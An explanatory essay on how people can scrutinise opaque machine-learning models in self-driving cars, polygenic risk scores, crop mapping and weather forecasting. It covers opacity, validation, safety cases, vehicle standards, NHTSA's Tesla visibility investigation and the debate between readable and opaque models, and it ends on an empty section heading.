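# Scrutinising opaque machine-learning models in driving, genetics, agriculture and environmental forecasting

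## What makes a learned model opaque

A machine-learning model is a computer program that calculates an output from inputs. Programmers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure uses examples to set its adjustable numbers, called parameters. Such models now steer taxis, estimate disease risk from DNA, map farmland and forecast the weather. Many are opaque, which means that people who need to know why the model gave an output, sometimes including those who built it, cannot find out because its workings are secret, they lack the technical training or the model is too complex.

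### Four predictions

A driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, comes up behind a double-parked van and plans a path around it. The safety of the passenger and everyone else on the street depends on that path. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, using state regulators' data, that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. In 2018 an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the car's perception software kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and that the car began braking late.

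A laboratory analyses a woman's DNA and reports that her inherited risk of heart disease is in the top 5 percent of the population. The ranking comes from a polygenic score, a weighted sum of many genetic variants. She and her doctor use it to decide whether she should start a cholesterol-lowering drug early. An error in the score could lead her to take the drug for decades with little benefit, or to skip a precaution she needs.

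A crop-mapping model uses a season of satellite images to label a ten-metre square of land "winter wheat". One wrong label matters very little, but a ministry may estimate the national harvest from millions of these labels, and a subsidy office may check a farmer's claim against a few dozen. Errors in the same direction can therefore distort a harvest estimate or delay a payment.

In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its older physics-based one. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures (ECMWF, 2025). National weather services in 35 states use the forecasts, according to heise online's *European Weather Service*. If ECMWF forecasts heavy rain over the Rhine in ten days' time, a reservoir operator has to decide whether to lower the water level. Lowering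 it wastes water if the rain never comes, but keeping the reservoir full may flood the valley if it does.

### How examples become parameters

Suppose an analyst wants to tell wheat from maize using two measurements of each field, its greenness in May (*m*) and in August (*a*), both on a scale from 0 to 1. Winter wheat is green in spring and gone by August, and maize is the other way round. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant:

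$$\text{score} = b + w_m m + w_a a$$

A score above 0.5 means wheat. The procedure sets the parameters from examples, called the training data. In this case, they are four fields that somebody has visited (the numbers are invented). Two are wheat, with greenness (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2), and should score 1. Two are maize, with greenness (0.3, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.7), and should score 0.

Training starts with all three parameters at zero, so every field scores 0. The "loss", which training tries to reduce, is the average squared error, and it starts at 0.5. At each step, the procedure uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, then moves all three that way. With a step size of 0.5, the first step gives *b* = 0.5, *w_m* = 0.375 and *w_a* = 0.125, and the loss drops to about 0.25. This step moves the August weight in the wrong direction, but the second makes it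 negative. After a couple of thousand steps, the parameters settle at 0.5, 1 and −1, where the loss is zero. Anyone can understand the finished model, which classifies a field as wheat if it was greener in May than in August.

Now let the analyst ask for something else, a score of 1 for either crop and 0 for pasture, which stays equally green in both months. No linear model can do it. A pasture at (0.55, 0.55) lies exactly halfway between the wheat field at (0.8, 0.3) and the maize field at (0.3, 0.8), so a linear model that gives both crops 1 must give the pasture 1 as well. A neural network gets round this by placing simple units between the inputs and the output. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. Two units are enough:

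$$h_1 = \max(0,\, m - a), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, a - m), \quad \text{score} = 2h_1 + 2h_2$$

This network has nine parameters, counting three constants that happen to be zero, and it is still readable. The unit *h*₁ responds to spring crops and *h*₂ to summer crops. But training could equally have ended here:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, m - a), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, 1 - m + a), \quad \text{score} = 4h_1 + 2h_2 - 2$$

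The two networks give the same score for every possible field. In this version, though, *h*₂ is active for almost every field, including pasture, and the wheat field's score of 1 is the sum of 2 from one unit, 1 from the other and a constant of −2. There is no good way to say what *h*₂ stands for, because a parameter has meaning only in combination with all the others.

A few lines of algebra can recover the plain rule from a model with nine parameters. Training a deep network for computer vision, the National Academies explain, means adjusting millions or billions of parameters. Such networks clearly extract informative features from images, but it is hard to determine how those features are defined or where they stop applying. Nobody can find gaps in what the network covers by inspecting its parameters.

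ECMWF's *AIFS Single v2*, the documentation for the version of the weather model in service since May 2026, lists the parameter file at 994 megabytes. At four bytes per number, the file can hold about 250 million numbers, which would take about eight years to read at one per second without sleeping. The model also moves forward only six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes forty passes through the network, each starting from the output of the last. All of this arithmetic can be inspected, but it contains nothing a forecaster would accept as a reason for the rain, such as a low-pressure system stalling over the Alps.

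### Rules that work without a derivation

The crop rule is a small example of a heuristic model, meaning one whose rule is fitted to examples and works often enough to be useful, but is not derived from a specification or a law of nature. Winter barley, like wheat, is green in May and gone by August, so the rule will classify a field of it as wheat with full confidence. The error arises because the examples included no barley, not because the arithmetic is wrong.

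Conventional safety software starts from a specification. An engineer writes down that the brakes must release when a wheel locks, a programmer writes code to do this, and a reviewer can trace the code back to the requirement. In a learned component, the data serve as the specification. The National Academies conclude that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. They also note that a 5 percent error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while established methods for critical subsystems aim for failure rates below one in a billion. The first figure counts errors per image and the second usually counts failures per hour, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units.

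ECMWF's older system, the Integrated Forecasting System, simulates the weather by stepping equations for the air's motion and heat forward in time. It approximates many processes, especially clouds, but a modeller can say which physical process each part represents. The learned model contains no such equations, though it relies heavily on their output. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), learned weather models mostly depend for training and forecasting on ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and on the estimates of the current atmosphere that its physics-based system produces.

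A model fitted to data can score well even when its simulated atmosphere circulates wrongly, as AIFS did before its recent upgrade. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that in the previous version, air rose and sank too strongly at the top of the atmosphere and the tropical circulation did not form properly. Version 2 corrects this, but the correction did not translate directly into better forecast scores.

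The same upgrade also caused distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it receives in use. ECMWF revised its physics-based system, which changed the starting data for the learned model, AIFS. When Clare and colleagues ran the old version of AIFS from the new starting data, its errors in air temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%, even though the weather itself had not changed. Further training on a few months of the new data removed the loss of skill, except for a small loss in Arctic temperatures. Clare and colleagues attributed this remaining loss to too few examples of winter sea ice.

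### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company may keep its model secret. The reader may lack the training to follow code or statistics. Or the model may be too large and intricate for anyone to follow, whatever their access and training. Disclosure deals with secrecy and teaching deals with lack of training, but neither helps much with complexity.

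Philosophers of science had separately linked opacity to complexity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys was writing about ordinary computer simulations, and by this definition a physics-based forecast is as opaque as a learned one, since no human could check every step of either.

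That result suggests that the definition leaves something out. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers it too narrow and defines opacity as how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise, which makes it a matter of degree. This fits the two weather models better, because a meteorologist can at least begin to explain the physical model's forecasts from its equations. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, raises a different objection, that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the person's limits. Beisbart's version is probably the most useful for somebody deciding whether to rely on a forecast, since it allows scrutiny to reduce opacity without eliminating it.

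Secrecy is the first obstacle for an outsider studying a self-driving car's model. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) outlines the company's design. One network fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects and other signals. Another, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. The full-size models are too big to run on board, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) described the account as revealing "a little more of its secret sauce", but it includes neither parameter counts nor weights.

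Even a fully disclosed model can be hard to understand because it is complex. Older driving systems work in stages (perception, localisation, planning and control), so engineers can trace a mistake to the stage that made it, although mistakes also carry over to later stages and accumulate. An end-to-end driving model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a path or control command without separately specified stages. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit this design with better overall performance but find it harder to explain.

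Waymo falls between the two. It trains its commercial model end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, but the model also produces readable intermediate results such as objects and road layout. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo acknowledges that a pure end-to-end system's decisions are hard to understand. It gives this as a reason for its separate onboard layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so it may also need scrutiny.

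The polygenic score is nearly the opposite case. It works like the linear wheat model, but with thousands or even millions of inputs instead of two. Researchers publish the weights of many scores, so anyone with the data can recompute the sum and see what each variant added. Patients, and quite often doctors, lack the training to interpret the result. They may not know how a percentile relates to the actual chance of a heart attack, or that a weight records a statistical association in the people studied and need not point to a biological cause. Geneticists cannot explain why most of the variants matter either, but that is a gap in biological knowledge rather than a problem with the calculation. When a company sells a score and keeps the weights private, secrecy also makes the score opaque.

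The crop map and the weather forecast are opaque mainly because their models are complex. Public agencies commonly document how they make their crop maps, and each input has a physical meaning, but a model that combines dozens of dates and colour bands quickly becomes too hard for an agronomist to follow. AIFS is the clearest of the four examples of opacity caused by complexity. Anyone can download its weights from ECMWF, and its developers are highly trained, so secrecy and lack of expertise explain little of its opacity. Both outputs are at least easy to check, by visiting the field or waiting ten days. The patient might wait thirty years, and even then, whether she had a heart attack would be very weak evidence of whether her score was right.

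### Explaining, validating, auditing, verifying

Checking a model's output against real-world observations differs from finding out why the model produced it, and people who scrutinise models easily misunderstand each other when they use one word for both. The crop models are small enough to show the difference.

Explaining a model means saying why it produced a given output. The linear model, for example, chose its label because the field was greener in May than in August. Validating a model means checking that it does what its users need under the conditions of use, so the analyst visits several hundred fields in the region and counts the wrong labels. In barley country the linear model would fail that test, even though its outputs can be fully explained. A system can also be valid but opaque. Two legal scholars, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), build a typology on this distinction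 in *Beyond Explainability*, which includes both "valid-opaque" systems and explainable systems that nobody has yet validated. They want regulators to rely more on validation, which they consider more practical where explanation is infeasible or too expensive, but they add that this must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque. Whether high-stakes uses should require a readable model in the first place is a separate dispute.

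An auditor, who may be the model's maker or an outsider, checks whether the model, its data and its use meet stated criteria. For the crop map, an auditor might check whether the training fields include small farms as well as large ones, who labelled them, and whether the subsidy office lets farmers contest a label. The auditor can do much of this without examining the model's internals.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a model's output can leave stated limits for any input in a stated set. (Engineers also use "verification" for any check that a system meets its specification, including tests.) For example, one can prove that the pasture network never scores a field above 0.5 if the field's greenness differs by less than 0.1 between the two months. The score is twice the difference, so it is below 0.2 for every such field, including those nobody has visited.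 The proof does not show whether those fields are actually pasture. Even this kind of proof is mostly unavailable for large networks. The National Academies report that existing methods cover narrow classes of input change, such as small alterations to an image's pixels, and do not scale to large, deep networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

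## Stating the safety claim and getting access to test it

Nobody can test the claim "the model is safe" without knowing which harm, conditions and failure rate it refers to. The National Academies treat every system as carrying some risk, which depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when that risk is below what society accepts for its use. To make the claim testable, an assessor must state the hazard, the operating domain (the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work), the behaviour required there, the tolerable failure rate and the evidence that would show whether the claim is true.

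### A pedestrian at an unlit crossing

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a pedestrian crossing at night on an unlit street. The hazard is that it fails to stop and hits someone. (The figures in this example are invented unless a source is named.) Car engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. Together, these ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding.

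Here the severity is the highest possible and no driver can step in, so the level depends on how often the situation arises. The same car on the same street gets a D if the assessor describes the situation as "driving at night", which takes up more than a tenth of the taxi's working hours, but a B if the assessor describes it as "a pedestrian on an unlit crossing", which takes up less than one percent. The broader description is the safer choice.

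Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) carried out this kind of analysis in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* for a network that detects objects in camera images. For failures in conditions absent from the network's training data, their safety goal is reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". The goal is sensible, but no test could show that the network falls short of it until someone adds conditions and numbers.

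The conditions come from the operating domain. For the taxi, they might be city streets with a 50 km/h limit, no street lighting, a dry or wet surface and no fog.

The required behaviour follows from the distance the taxi needs to stop. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, this is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the taxi travels about 7 metres during a half-second reaction time and another 24 while braking at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. Allowing a small margin, it must detect the pedestrian from 35 metres away. It cannot stop in time for somebody who steps out 20 metres ahead unless it has already slowed down. At 30 km/h it can stop in about 13 metres, which is why the National Academies want a vehicle to slow down and check again when its reading of the road ahead is uncertain.

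To set the tolerable failure rate, the assessor might start from the ASIL D figure of one failure in 100 million hours, listed in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026). Engineers normally apply this target to random hardware faults, so the assessor has to defend using it for a missed pedestrian. If the taxi meets a pedestrian on an unlit crossing once every ten hours, the target allows one failure in 10 million encounters.

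Gathering enough evidence for the claim is difficult. If a system fails with probability *p* per encounter, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to fall below 5 percent, *n* has to be about 3/*p*, which here means 30 million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every ten hours, that is 300 million hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 taxis working 20 hours a day would need nearly 14 years, and every software update in that time would change the system under test.

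Engineers get round this by dividing the target among components. Suppose the taxi brakes whenever its camera, lidar or radar detects a person, and that the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the lidar one in 1,000 and the radar one in 10. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million encounters. By the same formula, a team now needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss for the camera, 3,000 for the lidar and 30 for the radar, which it can manage with dummies on a closed road. But the argument depends on the misses being independent, which these tests do not check.

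### Tracing a requirement to code and a test

Conventional safety engineering follows the V-model. Down the left side of the V, a team turns hazards into system requirements and then into requirements for each component. At the bottom, programmers write the code. Up the right side, testers check each component against its requirement and then the whole system against the original hazards. For the taxi, one requirement might be "apply full braking within 0.2 seconds of receiving a pedestrian's position on the crossing". A reviewer can find the lines of code that do this, and a tester can send the software a position and time the response.

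In a neural network, no particular lines of code implement the requirement "report a pedestrian's position from 35 metres away", because the training data take the place of a written specification. The National Academies point out that nobody knows how to specify formally what it means for an image to contain a car, and the same is true of a person in a dark coat. Testers can measure how often the network misses somebody, but they cannot check from the code that it will detect people in every case.

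The National Academies propose rebuilding the chain around data. Designers would divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a crossing in rain. For each scenario and each learned component, they would specify how many training examples they need and how the examples must vary. They would estimate the number by plotting accuracy against the amount of data. Suppose the camera network misses 4 percent of pedestrians at night after training on 1,000 examples and 2 percent after 10,000. If every tenfold increase in examples halves the miss rate, reaching one miss in 1,000 would take about 200 million examples, and adding a second sensor might well be cheaper.

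The study also calls for each component to give calibrated probabilities, so that 99 percent of the pedestrians it places on the crossing with 99 percent confidence are really there. It recommends detectors that raise an alarm when an object is unfamiliar or the car has left its operating domain, although these detectors are usually learned too and make their own errors. It also recommends tests for accidental shortcuts. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector could similarly come to rely on the painted stripes of the crossing, and testers could check for this by editing the stripes out of the images.

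Even so, the study concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. It says engineers must redesign these components to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain.

### What the vehicle standards cover

**ISO 26262**, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It defines the ASIL ratings and requires engineers to derive safety goals from hazards and trace them through design and testing. It is very well suited to faults such as a failed brake sensor. But at the unlit crossing, the network may miss the pedestrian even when every chip and line of code works as designed.

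**ISO 21448** (2022) fills that gap. It covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, when a situation exceeds what the system can do or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun or dark clothing against wet asphalt. They cannot derive a complete list of these conditions from a learned model's design, so they depend on imagination, testing and experience on the road. Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

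**ISO/PAS 8800** addresses AI in road vehicles. ISO published it in 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full standard. Pavlitska and colleagues, who list it under 2022, consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars. Its remedies include redundancy, robustness tests and additional training data made by altering existing examples. These can all reduce errors, but a team that has applied them still has to find out how many remain.

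**UL 4600**, an American standard in its third edition since 2023, covers the safety case for an autonomous product. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence and reasoning to support each claim. Developers have to address known weaknesses of neural networks, such as outputs that change when an image is slightly altered. UL 4600 lets the developer choose the measures and justify the limits, which suits a new technology, but much then depends on how critically somebody reads the argument.

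### Access to the model

What an assessor can check depends on what the maker hands over. The table applies four kinds of access to the unlit crossing.

| Access | What the assessor can test | What the assessor cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the taxi stops for a dummy, and whether clothing, rain or speed changes the result | Whether a late stop came from late detection or poor planning |
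| Logs | When the network first reported the pedestrian, how confident it was and when the car braked | Why the network reported nothing, and what it would do in situations the fleet has not met |
| Training data | Whether the examples include unlit crossings and dark coats, and whether their labels are right | What the network learned from them |
| Weights, with the code to run them | How the network responds to any chosen image, which images make it fail and, by bound propagation (calculating limits on its output), whether small changes to an image could | Whether the chosen images resemble real streets, and how the whole car behaves |

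An assessor who has the weights still needs the other kinds of access. Without logs, the assessor could spend months searching for failures that never occur on a road.

Anyone with a car can test its driving system's outputs. AMCI Testing (2026), an automotive research firm, drove more than 1,000 miles in fair weather using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This driver-assistance system steers and brakes while the driver supervises. The firm reported strong lane positioning and vehicle control but unacceptable navigation errors. It left rain and fog to a later phase, so its results do not address the question US investigators have been asking about FSD since 2024.

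### The Tesla visibility investigation

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software, called the degradation detection system, to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

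NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla had begun work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency was also looking at six more recent incidents.

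In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA in effect asks Tesla for a testable safety claim. Tesla has to state how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between a condition coming into view, the alert and the system switching off. NHTSA also quotes Tesla's public claims and asks whether they are accurate. One of them, Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", sets no limit on the operating domain.

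In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for data logs, video and the car's planned path for each crash. For two versions of the detection software, it asks for the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, ten random examples of each condition that triggers a warning, and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks for a description of the detection logic, but not for the network's weights. NHTSA can therefore check whether Tesla trained the detector on enough dust, but to find out how the detector responds to a new dusty scene, the agency has to drive a car or rely on Tesla's tests.

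A detector that warns less often to avoid false alarms annoys fewer drivers but may miss more real hazards. NHTSA asks what trade-offs Tesla made to reduce false alarms, and why in 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the crash data and Tesla's internal tests. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as under way.

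The public can see very little of this evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The public knows one internal Tesla document only by its title, "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA quotes in its letter. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* rightly warns that the title proves nothing, since it could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case.

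In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla argues that releasing data on eight incidents would cause substantial competitive harm. The files reveal how its software works, what data its cars record and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. The concern is reasonable, because a rival could learn from the files what to log and which failures to look for. Crash files can also contain video and exact locations, which the people involved may want to keep private. NHTSA can still read the files if they are kept confidential.

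The argument for confidentiality is much weaker for results. A rival would learn very little about how to build a detector from the number of times it missed fog, but outsiders could use that number to check the safety claim. NHTSA's rules allow for this distinction, because a company that claims confidentiality normally also files a public version with only the sensitive passages removed. But NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists. Tesla did the same in a separate inquiry into its Cybercab robotaxi, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA's chief counsel rules on such requests.

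### How a safety case can mislead

A safety case can be wrong even if every statement in it is true, because the argument may rely on an unstated assumption that is false. The taxi's target of one failure in 10 million encounters depended on the camera, lidar and radar missing pedestrians independently. But a person half hidden behind a parked van is hard for all three to detect. Suppose the lidar misses one in 20 of the pedestrians the camera has missed, and the radar misses half of those that remain. All three then fail together once in 40,000 encounters, which is 250 times the target rate, even though each sensor has passed its own test.

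Some assumptions cannot be tested before deployment, even when the developer states them. To estimate how well a detector recognises unfamiliar objects, engineers hold back some unusual objects during training and test the detector on them later. The estimate is valid only if those objects are typical of the unfamiliar ones the detector will encounter in service, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this in advance. In a careful safety case, the developer would state this assumption and specify which observations in service would show it to be false.

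Evidence can also mislead when the maker selects it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. If so, a safety case based on the low number of known crashes would rest partly on gaps in the records. Someone defending the update could also cite the three crashes it might have affected and leave out the other six.

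Selective reporting can happen without any intent to deceive. A camera that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of missing none in 3,000 encounters. If a team repeats the test on twenty similar versions of the software, the chance of at least one perfect run is 64 percent, even if all the versions are equally good. If the safety case reports only that run, a reader will mistake a lucky result for proof of safety. The assessor should therefore agree the test plan before the first run and ask for the results of all twenty.

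## Choosing between a readable model and an opaque one

Before training a model, a developer can decide how much of it people will be able to read. A person can follow a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree from input to output. The same is true of an additive model, which has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values read from the curves. The developer can instead train an opaque model and attach explanations afterwards. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are good enough when an error can damage someone's health or take away their freedom.

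### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that adding an explanation to an opaque model is usually not an adequate substitute for using a readable one. If the explanation matched the model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people.

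An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Race correlates with age and criminal record in the data, so a simple approximation of COMPAS that uses race could work well even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Journalists at ProPublica built such an approximation and claimed that COMPAS depends on race.

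Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, at least when the inputs are meaningful columns in a table. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, 73 percent of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

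This comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, by Rudin's account, it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The three rules show only that keeping it secret brought no gain in accuracy. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence. Its organisers asked for opaque models with explanations, but an additive model did as well as the opaque ones.

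Finding a good short rule list takes work. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Searches like this can take impossibly long, although the Florida one took less than a minute. Rudin accepts that readable models need more computing and more expert time, but considers both a small burden compared with a flawed high-stakes decision.

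### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Why should an accurate readable model exist at all? The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect", after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime, for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition of the Rashomon set, the models whose loss *L* is within a tolerance ε of the best model *f*\* in a class *F*:

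$$R = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

Suppose a river authority has records for 1,000 days, each with three yes-or-no inputs: heavy rain, wet soil and a high river (the numbers are invented).

| Conditions | Days | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 6 |
| Rain only | 40 | 21 |
| Wet soil only | 150 | 9 |
| High river only | 80 | 8 |
| Rain and wet soil | 30 | 14 |
| Rain and high river | 40 | 36 |
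| Wet soil and high river | 20 | 12 |
| All three | 40 | 38 |

A model either gives a warning or does not in each of the eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. The most accurate one gives a warning wherever floods followed on more than half the days, and it makes 70 errors. But it is absurd, because when the river is low it gives a warning for heavy rain on dry soil and none for heavy rain on wet soil. It does this because floods followed on 21 of the 40 dry-soil days, just over half, and on 14 of the 30 wet-soil days, just under half.

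Allowing one percentage point more error raises the limit to 80 errors. Reversing the output for "rain only" adds two errors, for "rain and wet soil" another two, and for "wet soil and high river" four. Reversing any other output adds at least 32. Any combination of the first three reversals stays within the limit, so the Rashomon set contains 2³ = 8 models. These include "warn if there is heavy rain", with 76 errors, and "warn if at least two of the three conditions hold", with 74, either of which would fit on a card in the control room.

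The set is this large because in three of the situations the two outcomes are almost equally likely. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect to this kind of noise in the world. If the three conditions always determined the outcome, no other model would perform nearly as well as the best one.

A large Rashomon set does not guarantee a readable member. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that one exists, but only under certain assumptions. The argument, as set out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), depends on the assumption that every complex model has a simpler one within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set then has room for four separate balls of radius δ, it contains at least four simpler models. As a practical check, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training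 several very different kinds of model on the data. If they score about the same, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worth the effort.

The choice among equally accurate models still matters to individuals. The eight flood models disagree on 90 of the 1,000 days, so a household's warning on those days depends on which model the authority picked. Equally accurate models can also rank their inputs differently, as two crop models might, so an explanation of one may not apply to another.

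### The case for tested performance

Philosophers who defend opaque models often argue from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible mechanisms have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because their theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that they should remove as much tissue as possible, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. On this view, a doctor is better placed with good trial results alone than with a good but untested theory. If an opaque model finds more tumours than a readable one, insisting on the readable one leaves some patients undiagnosed.

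Those who defend the use of opaque models want regulators to approve each model only for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific disease, and only after trials comparing it with current practice. They also want regulators to keep checking the model once it is in use.

Both sides cite the same example. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the models rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Rudin's side argues that this shows why people must be able to read a model, since a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home. The other side replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the error would lie in using it for a decision nobody had tested. That reply is correct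 but incomplete, because somebody has to notice that the two uses differ, and this is much easier when the model visibly lists asthma as lowering risk.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A pill is the same in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can change with the equipment. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images, which identified the type of machine rather than the disease. A doctor also reviews the model's diagnosis, so a slightly less accurate model may lead to better treatment if the doctor can see what it leaves out and correct for it.

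Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, turn the medical intuition into a general theory, computational reliabilism. They wrote it for computer simulations, which nobody can check step by step. They argue that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces true results most of the time. They name four grounds for calling a process reliable: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they rate as weak on its own. Earlier, simpler versions by other philosophers required only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who is challenged must give reasons for trusting the checks as well, though they admit they cannot say where that chain of reasons ends.

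High accuracy on a test set does not satisfy this standard. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a network that sorted identity photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal", scoring 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When its makers shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photos. Durán still holds that its output does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, because nothing outside the network supports the inference from faces to crime. He adds that inspecting the network would not help. This seems too strong, because someone who learned that the output depended on the curve of the mouth could at least ask whether the network was detecting smiles.

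### Evidence outside the model

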